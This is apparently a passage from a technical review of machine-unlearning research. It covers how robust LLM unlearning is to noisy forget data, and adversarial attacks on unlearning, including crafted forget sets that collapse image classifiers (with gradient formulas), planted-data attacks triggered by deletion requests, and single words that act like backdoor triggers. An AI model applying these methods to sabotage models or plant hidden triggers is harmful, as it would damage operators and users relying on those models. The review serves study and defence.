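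The choice of strength matters for reading the results. Wang and colleagues tried masking between 0% and 90% of the tokens, found that forgetting held up until about 30%, and then made 30% the default for their other experiments. The later finding that masked data works almost as well as clean data is therefore partly built in. For the watermarks they chose KGW at strength 2 and SynthID with four rounds, as a compromise between detectability and text quality. That is reasonable, since few operators would use a watermark that ruins the text, but it does mean that the main results describe fairly mild noise. (The masked passage that the paper prints as an example is milder still, with 5 of its 86 words missing.)

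### Hazardous knowledge: little change

The main results come from RMU on the biology part of WMDP and from NPO on MUSE-Books. All figures except PrivLeak are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Forget set | WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | MMLU accuracy | MUSE verbatim recall | MUSE PrivLeak (target 0) | MUSE utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9 | 58.1 | 99.8 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
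| Clean | 32.3 | 56.9 | 0.00 | −42.1 | 57.2 |
| 30% masked | 33.8 | 56.3 | 0.05 | −49.4 | 55.3 |
| Paraphrased | 31.4 | 56.8 | 0.06 | −53.4 | 50.7 |
| KGW, strength 2 | 31.3 | 56.9 | 0.12 | −53.5 | 56.9 |
| SynthID, four rounds | 32.2 | 56.8 | 0.05 | −48.7 | 56.4 |

Unlearning with clean data lowers WMDP accuracy by 31.6 points, and the drop with each of the four noisy sets is within 1.5 points of that. Three of the noisy sets lower accuracy slightly more than clean data does, probably by chance.

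Wang and colleagues report a single value for each condition, without repeated runs or error bars, so their results don't show how much accuracy varies by chance. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, ran RMU on the same benchmark and model with five random subsets of the forget set. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.8 points, depending on the size of the subset. Their result for the full clean set was 30.5%, 1.8 points below the clean result in the table. The differences between noisy and clean data on WMDP are no larger than that gap.

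Stronger noise makes unlearning noticeably less effective. With KGW, accuracy after RMU rises to 36.5% at strength 4 and 37.6% at strength 6, and six rounds of SynthID give 34.7%. Because the watermarked sets are paraphrases, the effect of the watermark alone should be measured against the plain paraphrase, which gives 31.4%. By that measure, KGW at strength 6 reduces forgetting by about 6 percentage points. Even with this barely readable text, RMU achieves more than four fifths of the accuracy reduction it gets from clean data.

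NPO on WMDP shows the same trend. WMDP accuracy after unlearning rises from 26.0% with clean data to 32.7% with KGW at strength 6. But NPO also does much more damage, cutting MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 44.4% with clean data and to 46.1% with the strongest KGW watermark. Heavy noise seems to weaken unlearning, so that it removes less of the target knowledge and spares more of the rest.

### Harry Potter: it depends on the score

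On MUSE-Books, verbatim recall falls from 99.8 to almost zero with every forget set. Because the score has reached its floor, we can't use it to tell whether noise has weakened the unlearning. Pal and colleagues report a verbatim recall of 14.3 for a model that never trained on the novels, because some continuations resemble the original by chance. The same model scores 28.9 on questions about the books, while NPO with clean data scores 1.2. NPO therefore pushes both scores below those of a model that never trained on the books.

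PrivLeak has more room to improve. Unlearning on clean data improves it by 15.4 points, on SynthID or masked data by 8 or 9, and on plain paraphrases or KGW data by only about 4. Paraphrasing thus loses roughly three quarters of an already small improvement. According to the MUSE paper, the retrained model's AUC is generally about 0.5. On that assumption, the outsider's AUC differs from 0.5 by 0.29 before unlearning, 0.21 after unlearning on clean data and 0.27 after unlearning on paraphrases.

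A plausible reason is that the outsider's test measures the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of the books, whereas NPO lowers the probability of the sentences it is given, and a paraphrase consists of different sentences. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) defines the ideal forget set as the original text together with everything that carries the same information. By that definition, a paraphrase belongs in the forget set but does not replace the original. WMDP tests only for the information, so paraphrases do much better on it.

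Utility falls from 57.2 with clean data to 50.7 with paraphrases. But the two watermarked sets are also paraphrases, and they lower utility by less than one point, so at least part of the drop is likely to be chance unless watermarks somehow protect utility. The PrivLeak result is more convincing because all four noisy sets do worse than the clean one, though all four comparisons rely on the same single clean run.

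It is hard to say how much that run might have varied. Pal and colleagues used the same benchmark, base model and method with clean data and got a PrivLeak of −31.0 and a utility of 31.3. The two clean results differ by 11 points on leakage and 26 on utility, so differences in set-up between two papers can matter more than the noise does. Wang and colleagues used one configuration for all their MUSE-Books forget sets, so different tuning cannot explain the differences in the table.

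Repeating the unlearning would help, but it isn't enough if every run begins from the same trained model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, split the variance of an unlearning score into a part that comes from training, $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$, and a part that comes from unlearning, $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$. An average over $I$ trained models, with $J$ unlearning runs on each, has variance

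$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

Repeating unlearning on one trained model does not reduce the first term, which can be large. One unlearning method for image classifiers gave identical results whenever it started from the same model, but accuracy on the forget set varied by a standard deviation of about 21 points between starting models that differed only in their training seed. A tester could produce several starting models for MUSE-Books by repeating the fine-tuning on the novels, but the knowledge tested by WMDP comes from the original pretraining, which hardly anyone can afford to repeat.

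### Do the models forget the same things?

Two models can have the same accuracy but miss different questions, so Wang and colleagues compared the WMDP questions that the model got wrong after clean unlearning with those it got wrong after unlearning with each kind of noise. For every kind of noise, the questions missed in both cases made up more than 93% of those missed in at least one.

If each model missed 68% of the questions and the errors were independent, 46% of the questions would be missed by both models and 90% by at least one, a ratio of about 51%. That baseline is somewhat low, because the original model already misses 36% of the questions and both unlearned models probably still miss those. If the errors are independent only among the questions the original model got right, the ratio is about 62%. The observed 93% is far above either figure, and means that one model is right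 and the other wrong on only about 5% of the questions.

The overlap in errors is good evidence that the two models behave alike on this test, but weaker evidence for Wang and colleagues' inference that they have lost the same knowledge. Models that have to guess can rely on the same shortcuts, and they will then miss the same questions whatever they have forgotten. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. *Leak@$k$* (2025) added a fifth option for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12% of the time, the model after RMU 63%, and the model after NPO 94%. So many of the answers behind the error sets may be choices the models made only because they had no such option.

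### Key terms

Wang and colleagues argue that unlearning is robust to this noise because it depends mostly on a small share of the words, which usually survive. They had a language model list every term in the forget set related to biology, chemistry or disease, and did the same for the noisy sets. The overlap with the original list was 89.4% after masking, 94.5% after paraphrasing and 92.3% with KGW.

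Masking 30% of the tokens loses only about 11% of the terms because the comparison is between lists of distinct terms, so a term counts as preserved if even one occurrence is left unmasked. A word that occurs once has a 30% chance of disappearing, but a word that occurs three times has a less than 3% chance.

They then removed every word except the key terms and unlearned on those with RMU, and the model forgot about as much as with the full text. Pal and colleagues had tried this earlier, with 300 passes over the data, and found that key terms gave most of the effect but fell somewhat short of the full passages. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) starts from a similar idea and presents a method that learns how much weight to give each token. On TOFU, with a one-billion-parameter model, the method scored 0.041 on the forget set, where lower is better, against 0.100 for NPO. It also scored higher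 than NPO on the retain set. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that some tokens matter much more than others.

### The same budget in the hands of an attacker

If forgetting depends on a few words, as the saliency account suggests, random masking is a weak test of how much masking can affect it.

If 15% of the tokens in a 512-token passage, the length that Wang and colleagues used for RMU, belong to key terms, the passage has 77 key tokens. Randomly masking 30% of the passage blanks 154 tokens, including about 23 of the key tokens, give or take 4. It removes half of the key tokens in only a few passages out of 100,000, and all of them with a probability of about $2\times10^{-48}$. The RMU experiments used 800 passages, so almost certainly no passage lost even half of its key tokens.

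Someone who chooses which tokens to mask can remove all 77 using half the budget. This masks 15% of the tokens, well within the range where random masking does no harm. The remaining text is mostly common words, and unlearning on those may do a different kind of damage.

Whether such a mask would stop the forgetting is an open question. Wang and colleagues showed that key terms are sufficient for forgetting, but not that they are necessary. RMU acts on the activations of every token, and a passage about tests in infected patients may still be recognizable as biology without the names of the diseases. In their results, forgetting weakens at high masking ratios, but this doesn't settle the question because a 90% mask removes most of the other words as well as the key terms.

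Researchers could run the missing experiment with little effort by masking only the key terms and, as a control, masking the same number of other words instead. If forgetting fails when the key terms are masked but still works when the other words are, the key terms are necessary. Wang and colleagues did not test adversarial corruption, which they list as a limitation. They also warn that adversaries could exploit the tolerance for poor data by submitting low-quality or hostile deletion requests.

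### How much of the forget set can go missing?

Results from Pal and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the attack would work so easily. They discarded whole articles instead of words from their full WMDP biology forget set, which has 600 articles. With a random 5% of the articles (30), RMU reduced accuracy to 28.0%, slightly lower than the 30.5% it reached with all 600. Pal and colleagues call this a coreset effect, after the term for a small subset that can stand in for a whole dataset. More elaborate ways of choosing the articles did little better than random selection.

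Those 30 articles contain only about 14% of the key terms in the full set. So unlearning can still work when most key terms are missing, and the high overlap that Wang and colleagues measured may be more than is necessary. An attacker might have to remove nearly every key term to have much effect.

However, the small sets needed more passes. Pal and colleagues went through the full set once, the 5% subset 20 times and a 1% subset of six articles 100 times, which kept the total amount of text processed the same. The remaining terms were therefore repeated far more often. Masking words doesn't add this repetition unless the operator notices the problem and trains for longer. This may be why masking most of the tokens weakens forgetting but discarding most of the articles doesn't.

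The coreset effect also looks weaker for privacy. On the MUSE news articles, running NPO on a random 10% of the forget set reduced verbatim recall from 58.3 to 20.5, almost exactly the score of a retrained model. But PrivLeak stayed at −99.6, no better than the −98.7 before unlearning, so testing recall alone would have missed the problem, as with the paraphrased novels. Using the full forget set overshot in the other direction, to 107.4.

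Pal and colleagues suspect that small subsets are enough because the examples in these benchmarks resemble each other, and they expect the effect to shrink if the examples were independent. Personal facts are closer to being independent. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 fictional TOFU authors, then tried to make it unlearn five of the ten. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the average probability of a correct answer had fallen from nearly 1 to 0.31 for those five facts. It fell to 0.62 for the other five and to 0.66 for unrelated authors, so the facts left out of the request were affected little beyond the general damage to the model.

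*PrivUn* (2026) seems to contradict this. After gradient ascent with a retain term, an active attack's recovery rate was 53.1% for private data in the request and 53.3% for private data left out. *PrivUn* interprets the similar rates as a sign that forgetting spreads. But damage unrelated to the request could also produce similar rates, and Kim and colleagues' comparison with unrelated authors is a way to distinguish the two explanations. Given this evidence, assuming that an incomplete request protects the facts it leaves out would be unwise.

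Forget requests can also include facts the model never learned. When Kim and colleagues added five such facts per author, the probability of correct answers about unrelated authors fell to 0.41, compared with 0.66 without the added facts. The harm looks smaller on a score that compares the wording of the answers, 0.61 against 0.64. By contrast, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) varied the share of factually correct items in a forget set from 0% to 100% and found that unlearning by gradient ascent hardly changed. The two results are compatible, because in the second experiment the model had written the forget set itself, and its false statements probably reflected things it had in some sense learned. Unlearning may depend on whether the model has learned a statement rather than on whether the statement is true.

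An operator who has only the name of a subject can have a language model write the whole forget set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) found that synthetic textbook chapters perform nearly as well as the expert-made WMDP set and sometimes better. Simpler approaches, such as asking for a list of key facts or filtering existing text, gave less consistent results, sometimes much worse.

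A copyright request may name a song without listing the documents that contain it. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched a training corpus for "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found pieces of its lyrics in at least 147 documents, including a Python file and a restaurant review. To test how this scattering affects unlearning, they used BM25, a standard keyword search, to build forget sets for 50 songs or books. They then counted how many 100-character continuations the model could still reproduce with a probability of at least one in a thousand.

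With the same forget sets, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) cut this count by an average of 10.5% across three models, RMU by 32.8%, and UNDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions, by 98.2%. UNDIAL also suppressed 83.5% of the continuations from works that nobody had asked to remove. No tested combination was selective. A forget set good enough for one algorithm can be nearly useless for another, so a result for RMU and NPO may not hold for other unlearning algorithms.

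### When the training data was faulty

In all these experiments, the fault lies in the forget set. Related work deals with faults in the training data, such as wrong labels or images planted by an attacker. The operator discovers some of the bad examples, uses them as the forget set, and wants to remove the effect of all of them. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) named this problem. The usual ideal of retraining on everything outside the forget set fails here because the undiscovered examples are still in the retain set. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that the task becomes harder as the share of bad examples discovered falls.

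Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, added a second factor, regularity, or how much the bad examples have in common. They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in one of three ways. Random wrong labels have low regularity, labels swapped between two classes have medium regularity, and a visual trigger that sends every marked image to the same class has high regularity. They revealed between 10% and 100% of the bad images to each unlearning method. Most existing methods worked in one part of this range and failed badly elsewhere.

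Schoepf and colleagues' method, REM, adds spare neurons to the network. It first uses NPO to remove the known bad examples from the original neurons, which damages the model. It then repairs the model with the full training set, while sending all the known bad examples along one shared path through the spare neurons. They hope that undiscovered bad examples will also mainly affect these neurons, which REM deletes at the end. The score is accuracy on the corrupted images, judged by their true labels, multiplied by accuracy on clean test images. Averaged over all conditions, REM scores 73.4 with a standard error of 1.4, against 56.4 for NPO, 48.5 for retraining and 31.7 for no unlearning.

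Regularity in the data helps explain when an incomplete forget set is good enough. Thirty papers on infectious disease have a lot in common with the other 570, whereas an author's birthplace is little help in predicting their prizes. But regularity can also make omissions more harmful when a method continues to train on the retain set. An overlooked image with a wrong label mostly affects the model's answer for that image, while a few overlooked images with the trigger can teach the model to respond to the trigger wherever it appears.

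## Searching for the worst forget set in image classifiers

Wang and colleagues measured how well unlearning copes with noise by sampling altered forget sets. To test the worst case, a tester must search for the most harmful set. This is easier with images than with text, because a pixel value can change by a tiny amount, so the search can follow a gradient. Huang and colleagues ran such a search on image classifiers in *Unlearn and Burn*. Their search is a good model for a worst-case test, though it leaves out one important control.

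### How the search works

The attacker is a data owner who asks the operator to delete some images but submits altered versions of them, with the original labels. The operator doesn't check them. The attacker wants the unlearned model to fail on data that nobody asked to remove, either in general or within one class. In the basic version, the attacker holds some of the training images and knows the unlearning algorithm. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only query the model's loss.

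If $X$ stands for the altered images and $U$ for the unlearning algorithm, the attacker looks for the $X$ that maximises

$$g(X)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big(U(\theta,X)\big),$$

the loss on retained data after unlearning has run. To follow the gradient of $g$, the attacker has to differentiate through the unlearning itself. This is simpler than it sounds, because the operator makes one pass over the forget set in batches of 128 images, and no forget set in the study has more than 100. GA therefore consists of a single update. Leaving out weight decay, it is

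$$\theta'=\theta+\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_j,y_j),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, $m$ is the number of images and $\eta$ is the learning rate. By the chain rule, the gradient of $g$ with respect to the pixels of image $j$ is

$$\nabla_{x_j}g=\frac{\eta}{m}\,\nabla_{x_j}\big[v\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_j,y_j)\big],\qquad v=\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta'),$$

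with $v$ held fixed during the differentiation. The vector $v$ is the direction in which a change to the weights raises the retain loss fastest. The attacker adjusts the pixels so that the unlearning update moves the weights further in that direction, then simulates the unlearning again, recomputes $v$ and repeats. A thousand rounds on CIFAR-10 took about 72 seconds of GPU time.

A black-box attacker can't compute this gradient and has to estimate it. They draw a random change $\Delta$ of length 1, measure $g$ on either side of the current images, and use

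$$\frac{g(X+\Delta)-g(X-\Delta)}{2}\,\Delta.$$

On average this points along the true gradient, but a typical draw captures only about $1/\sqrt D$ of the gradient's length, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. This fraction is 1/175 for ten CIFAR-10 images and 1/554 for 100, so the search gets harder as the forget set grows.

Despite the name, the "black-box" attacker gets much more information than an ordinary outside user would. Each measurement of $g$ is the retain loss after unlearning on a trial forget set, so someone with the weights would have to run the trials and report the results, at least 2,000 of them for a thousand rounds. The black-box results are better read as showing what a search can do without gradients.

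### What it did to the models

The CIFAR-10 target was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, from a 2023 unlearning competition. The ImageNet target was a larger ResNeXt-50, trained on that dataset's photographs in a thousand categories. For each forget-set size, Huang and colleagues drew five random sets of training images, attacked each set with a range of step sizes and numbers of rounds, and kept the most damaging result.

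Unlearning unaltered images does little harm to accuracy. Mean accuracy on the retain set was 97.9% when ten images were forgotten and between 99.1% and 99.4% for larger forget sets, and test accuracy was 87% to 88%. These figures appear to be for CIFAR-10. For forget sets of 100, the standard deviation of retain accuracy is oddly large, at 6.2 points with a mean of 99.4%. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, it must have been much lower for a few of these sets, unless the figure is a misprint.

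In the worst case, the white-box search reduced test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the loss in retain accuracy over the five draws, in percentage points, with the largest loss in brackets. "Transfer" refers to forget sets that the attacker optimised on a substitute model.

| Images | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-10, transfer | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
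|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 ± 2.8 (93.7) | 39.0 ± 4.4 (42.1) | 48.4 ± 13.5 (68.0) | 32.0 ± 26.8 (70.6) | 69.0 ± 16.6 (80.3) |
| 20 | 93.2 ± 1.1 (95.1) | 27.0 ± 11.3 (35.0) | 29.4 ± 7.9 (37.4) | 79.6 ± 21.3 (96.4) | 59.5 ± 42.9 (92.8) |
| 50 | 91.9 ± 1.3 (94.4) | 15.6 ± 6.7 (20.3) | 11.6 ± 3.4 (14.2) | 94.8 ± 2.1 (96.8) | 55.8 ± 45.6 (94.6) |
| 100 | 92.4 ± 1.7 (95.5) | 11.9 ± 2.5 (15.3) | 3.6 ± 0.3 (3.9) | 96.7 ± 0.3 (96.9) | 26.4 ± 29.6 (56.0) |

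When the attacker has the model's weights, the attack on CIFAR-10 works about equally well on every draw of starting images. On ImageNet, the outcome depends heavily on which images the attacker starts from, especially when there are few of them. For the black-box attack with 50 images, if the model lost 93 points on three draws and none on the other two, the mean and spread would almost exactly match those in the table. The share of draws that break the model would be a more useful summary of such results than an average.

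With ten ImageNet images, the black-box search did more than twice as much damage on average as the white-box search. An attacker who has the weights can also run the black-box search, so the white-box search must have missed more harmful forget sets. Any search can miss such sets, so for every figure in the table, the true worst case is at least that bad and may be worse.

The abstract of the published version reports that the best black-box results were a test accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet, and Huang and colleagues also report an 89.6% drop in retain accuracy on CIFAR-10. These figures don't match their detailed results. When the black-box search on CIFAR-10 started from training images, the largest drop was 42 points on the retain set and 38 on the test set, which would leave a test accuracy of about 49%. Even the most damaging black-box search they list for CIFAR-10,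 which started from random pixels, lowered retain accuracy by only 67 points. The detailed figures are safer to rely on until someone explains the difference.

The main search also has no explicit perturbation budget. Huang and colleagues did add a limit on total pixel distance when they tested whether an operator could detect the attack, and they report that the limit made the attack slightly less effective. But the table doesn't give the worst case $W$ for any stated $\varepsilon$, so nobody can use it to compare two unlearning methods at the same budget.

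### Which assumptions matter

Adding a retain term to the objective did not prevent large drops. Huang and colleagues tested gradient difference and the variant that penalises changes in the model's predictions on retain data. With both, the largest drop was at least 89 points at every forget-set size on both datasets. The attacker also doesn't need to know which of the three algorithms the operator uses. With 20 CIFAR-10 images, forget sets optimised for one algorithm caused drops of 91 to 94 points under another.

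The single update probably explains both results. Before the first update, the model's predictions haven't changed, so the penalty for changing them is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and it can't influence that update. The ordinary retain loss has a gradient near zero as well, because training has already minimised it. If the two variants also take only one step, as the description of the set-up implies, they are practically the same algorithm as plain GA. The experiment is then little evidence of whether a retain term would protect a model over hundreds of updates, when it could influence the later ones.

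Access to the model matters much more. For the transfer test, Huang and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ran the white-box search on it, and submitted the resulting forget sets to the target model. Sets of ten images lowered the target's accuracy by up to 68 points, but sets of 100 lowered it by no more than 4. This is the most realistic of the attacks, but it still favours the attacker, since the substitute has the same architecture as the target and was trained on the same dataset. The reported drops are also the largest across the attack's settings, and an attacker who can't try those settings on the target wouldn't know which to choose.

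The black-box search does not need to start from training images. When it started from random pixels on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 67 points with ten images and 21 points with 100, more than when it started from real training images. When it started from images in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories, it lowered accuracy by 31 and 9 points. The attacker still needs information about the retained data, which it gets from the retain loss after each trial. An operator who compares requests with stored records would easily notice random pixels.

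In all these tests, the attacker controls the entire forget set. A busy operator might combine several people's requests, and GA averages the gradients over the batch. If ten of the attacker's images were batched with 90 ordinary ones, their contribution to the update would be a tenth as large. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, suggest that ordinary requests could either dilute an attack or make it worse by removing more knowledge. They leave the question open, but it would be worth testing because combining requests takes the operator almost no effort.

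Huang and colleagues list two further limits themselves. They studied only image classification, and only unlearning based on gradient ascent.

### The missing control

Comparing natural and adversarial perturbation requires a third condition, in which the tester unlearns on images with random changes of the same size as the attacker's. Huang and colleagues compare altered images only with unaltered ones, so their results show that the attack does enormous damage, but not how much of that damage comes from the attacker's choice of direction.

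A trained model fits its training images well, so the loss gradient on them is small and so is the GA update. Any change that makes the model misclassify an image will make the update larger, and random noise might do that too. The square-root rule suggests that random changes would do far less harm than adversarial ones, but it assumes that the changes are small and that the model responds smoothly, which a model that collapses after one update does not.

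Huang and colleagues came close to running this control. They made JPEG copies of the forget images at several quality levels for their detection tests, but they don't report unlearning on those copies, which would have tested natural noise. They also started searches from random pixels but don't report the damage before the search began. A full control would measure the length of each successful attack, draw perhaps a hundred random changes of the same length, and run GA once on each. Since the search already simulates unlearning a thousand times or more, this would increase the computation by at most about a tenth.

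*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) illustrates why the control is worth running, because it shows that a worst-case search doesn't always find much more damage than Gaussian noise does. The paper measures how badly unlearning damages a model's behavior near the forgotten images, using either the search or the noise to pick the nearby points. For a gradient-ascent method on CIFAR-10, the damage score was 0.327 with the search and 0.316 with noise. For a method that trains on random labels, noise gave the higher score, 0.204 against 0.156. The noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel value, may have been larger than the searched changes. The paper applies these perturbations after unlearning, so the result doesn't carry over to altered forget sets.

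### Other ways to attack through a request

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, study an attack that makes a model misclassify particular test images, such as a stop sign, rather than ruining the whole model. The operator lets people correct their records as well as delete them. The attacker requests small corrections, supposedly to remove noise or private details, and chooses them so that the updated model makes the intended errors. Unlike the main search of Huang and colleagues, this attack explicitly limits how much each pixel can change.

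The same group then studied which records an attacker should ask to have removed, in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2023). In the static attack, the attacker submits all requests at once. Each record is either in the request or not, which rules out a gradient search, so the group replaces this yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1 and rounds it at the end. In the sequential attack, requests arrive one at a time from other people, and the attacker owns no training data. The attacker decides whether to tamper with each request, for instance by turning a deletion into a slight modification, to steer the weights towards a chosen target. This requires access to other people's requests, which the attacker in *Unlearn and Burn* doesn't need.

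Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what deletion can do. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of weight change and is strongly convex with constant $M$, then deleting $k$ of $N$ records moves the best weights by at most

$$\frac{2L}{M}\cdot\frac{k}{N}.$$

Under these conditions, removing any 1% of the records moves the weights by at most $0.02\,L/M$. The bound doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because their losses aren't strongly convex. It also covers only real records and exact retraining. An altered image can have a far larger gradient than any record in the training set, and the bound doesn't limit the damage from subtracting that gradient.

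An attacker can also weaken a model's resistance to later attacks while leaving its ordinary accuracy alone. *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack of this kind, called AdvUA. It was applied to models trained to resist small changes to their inputs, using test images on which attacks had failed. For each test image, the attacker asks the operator to delete unaltered training images that lie near it in the model's internal representation, in the direction an attack would push it. The deletions leave the model with few training examples in that region.

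After 100 deletions per test image, attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded about 88% of the time. Deleting the same number at random achieved little, and deleting the nearest training images achieved only slightly more. This comparison shows that the attacker's choice of images accounts for most of the effect. *Unlearn and Burn* lacks a comparison of this kind. Larger random deletions, of between 2% and 10% of the training images, did make these models noticeably easier to attack.

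AdvUA works even when the unlearning is exact. SISA trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only the models whose part contained a deleted record, so no trace of the record remains. With 50 deletions, about 66% of attacks still succeeded against SISA. The damage comes from the absence of the data, which the operator agreed to delete, so better unlearning algorithms can't prevent it.

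*Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents DDPA, an attack that starts before the model is trained. The attacker adds several groups of images to the training set, designed so that deleting each group pushes the weights in a different known direction. These directions are spread evenly, like lines from the centre of a regular polyhedron to its corners. Later, the attacker picks a target, works out which change to the weights would achieve it, and requests deletion of the groups that together produce that change. In earlier attacks of this type, the attacker had to choose the target before planting the data.

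Zhou and colleagues compared DDPA with nine other attacks, including the static attack and AdvUA, on a network trained on CIFAR-100. The attacker's data made up 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. The figures give the percentage of attacks that succeeded under five unlearning methods.

| Attack | First-order | Second-order | Unrolled SGD | Amnesiac | SISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 80.0 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
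| AdvUA | 80.2 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| DDPA | 92.0 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 89.7 |

The first three methods estimate how the weights would differ without the deleted data. Amnesiac unlearning stores the weight updates from training and subtracts the relevant ones. DDPA outperforms the other attacks in every comparison, but its lead over the static attack is as small as one point. Its lead is much larger when the attacker doesn't know the target in advance. The other attacks then had to divide their planted data among up to 20 possible targets, and the weakest fell to a success rate of 5.9%, while DDPA reached 88.3%.

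DDPA is also much harder to notice than the attack of Huang and colleagues. It never succeeded before the deletion request, and the request lowered general test accuracy by only four to six points. An operator who monitors overall accuracy would immediately see the collapse in *Unlearn and Burn* but might accept a drop of this size as a normal result of removing 5% of the data. Inspecting the request may not help either. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack that spreads a weak malicious signal through the training data and then activates it with deletion requests whose contents are unaltered.

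According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), existing attacks on unlearning either require preparation before the unlearning or compare the model before and after it. Huang and colleagues' attack and AdvUA do neither. An operator who relied on that summary would guard the training data and the old weights but overlook the unlearning request.

### Repair after the damage

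Jasiorski and colleagues propose repairing a model after a harmful request instead of blocking the request. In their method, which they call healing, the operator sets aside spare images before training. After unlearning, the operator trains the model further on the retained data plus spare images that resemble the deleted ones.

They tested it on two approximate unlearning methods, using handwritten digits. One method uses influence functions to estimate each record's effect on the weights. Removing 25 images of the digit 7 this way left an average accuracy of 90.9%, while removing 25 images selected for their poor scores under the model left 10.9%. The attacker's choice of images made little difference to the other method, which adds calibrated noise to the weights. Its average accuracy was 84.3% after removing the images of the digit 7 and 82.4% after removing the selected images.

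The noise-based method has a different weakness. When Jasiorski and colleagues used it to remove a random 5% of the training images, the model's accuracy fell to chance level on all three of their datasets. Retraining lost almost no accuracy even when they removed 30%. A test with honest requests would be enough to expose this weakness.

Healing recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the worst case, five further passes over the data raised accuracy from 11.7% to 87.7% with similar spare images and to 92.7% with random ones, so the further training probably matters more than the resemblance. But five passes are half of the original training, which gives up much of the saving that approximate unlearning is meant to provide. A single pass reached 74.7% with similar images and 65.7% with random ones.

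Jasiorski and colleagues tested healing only on deletions of real training images. We don't know whether it would also repair the damage caused by Huang and colleagues' altered images, but an operator who still has the retained data could easily test this.

Work in 2026 has extended both attacks and defences to language models. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* describes an attack that makes a model give wrong answers with convincing reasoning after it unlearns certain examples. Appending an optimised string of tokens to the forget data generally did more harm than selecting influential training examples alone. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes that users submit only a minimal description of what the model should forget, and that the system build the forget set itself. An attacker could then no longer directly optimise the contents of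 the forget set, but could still choose what to name in the request.

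## How ordinary words in forget data can damage a language model

After unlearning, a language model can fail on an unrelated question that happens to contain a word from the forget set, even if nobody has attacked the model or altered the set. This happens because unlearning algorithms treat all the words in the set alike. An attacker who can change which words the set contains can exploit this.

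### One word in an unrelated question

Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, trained models to unlearn the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP and then tested them on altered MMLU questions. They replaced one random wrong answer in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. For example, a question about the facial nerve would offer three descriptions of paralysis and the name of a virus. The irrelevant option should make each question slightly easier. It did for the original Zephyr-7B, but the unlearned models' accuracy fell sharply.

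| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | With the word | With the word, after the noise remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| NPO + KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO + MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO + MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

Adaptive RMU scales its random vector to the length of the original activations. DPO (direct preference optimization) resembles NPO but also trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". KL and MSE are two penalties for changing the model's predictions on retain data.

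A single word lowers the accuracy of the model unlearned with DPO + MSE to 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the word was present, models lost an average of 23.3% of the original model's accuracy under the three methods that misdirect activations, and 43.3% under the six based on preferences. None of the models lost more than five points on ordinary MMLU questions, so an evaluator who ran only the usual test would have missed the problem.

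Huu-Tien and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden association that an attacker trains into a model so that a trigger in the input changes its behavior. The forget loss trains the model to respond to forget-set text with meaningless activations or improbable answers. The model learns to link this response to individual words, any of which can then trigger it in other contexts. If so, a stronger response to forget data should make those words more disruptive. Accuracy on the altered questions did fall when the researchers lengthened RMU's target vector.

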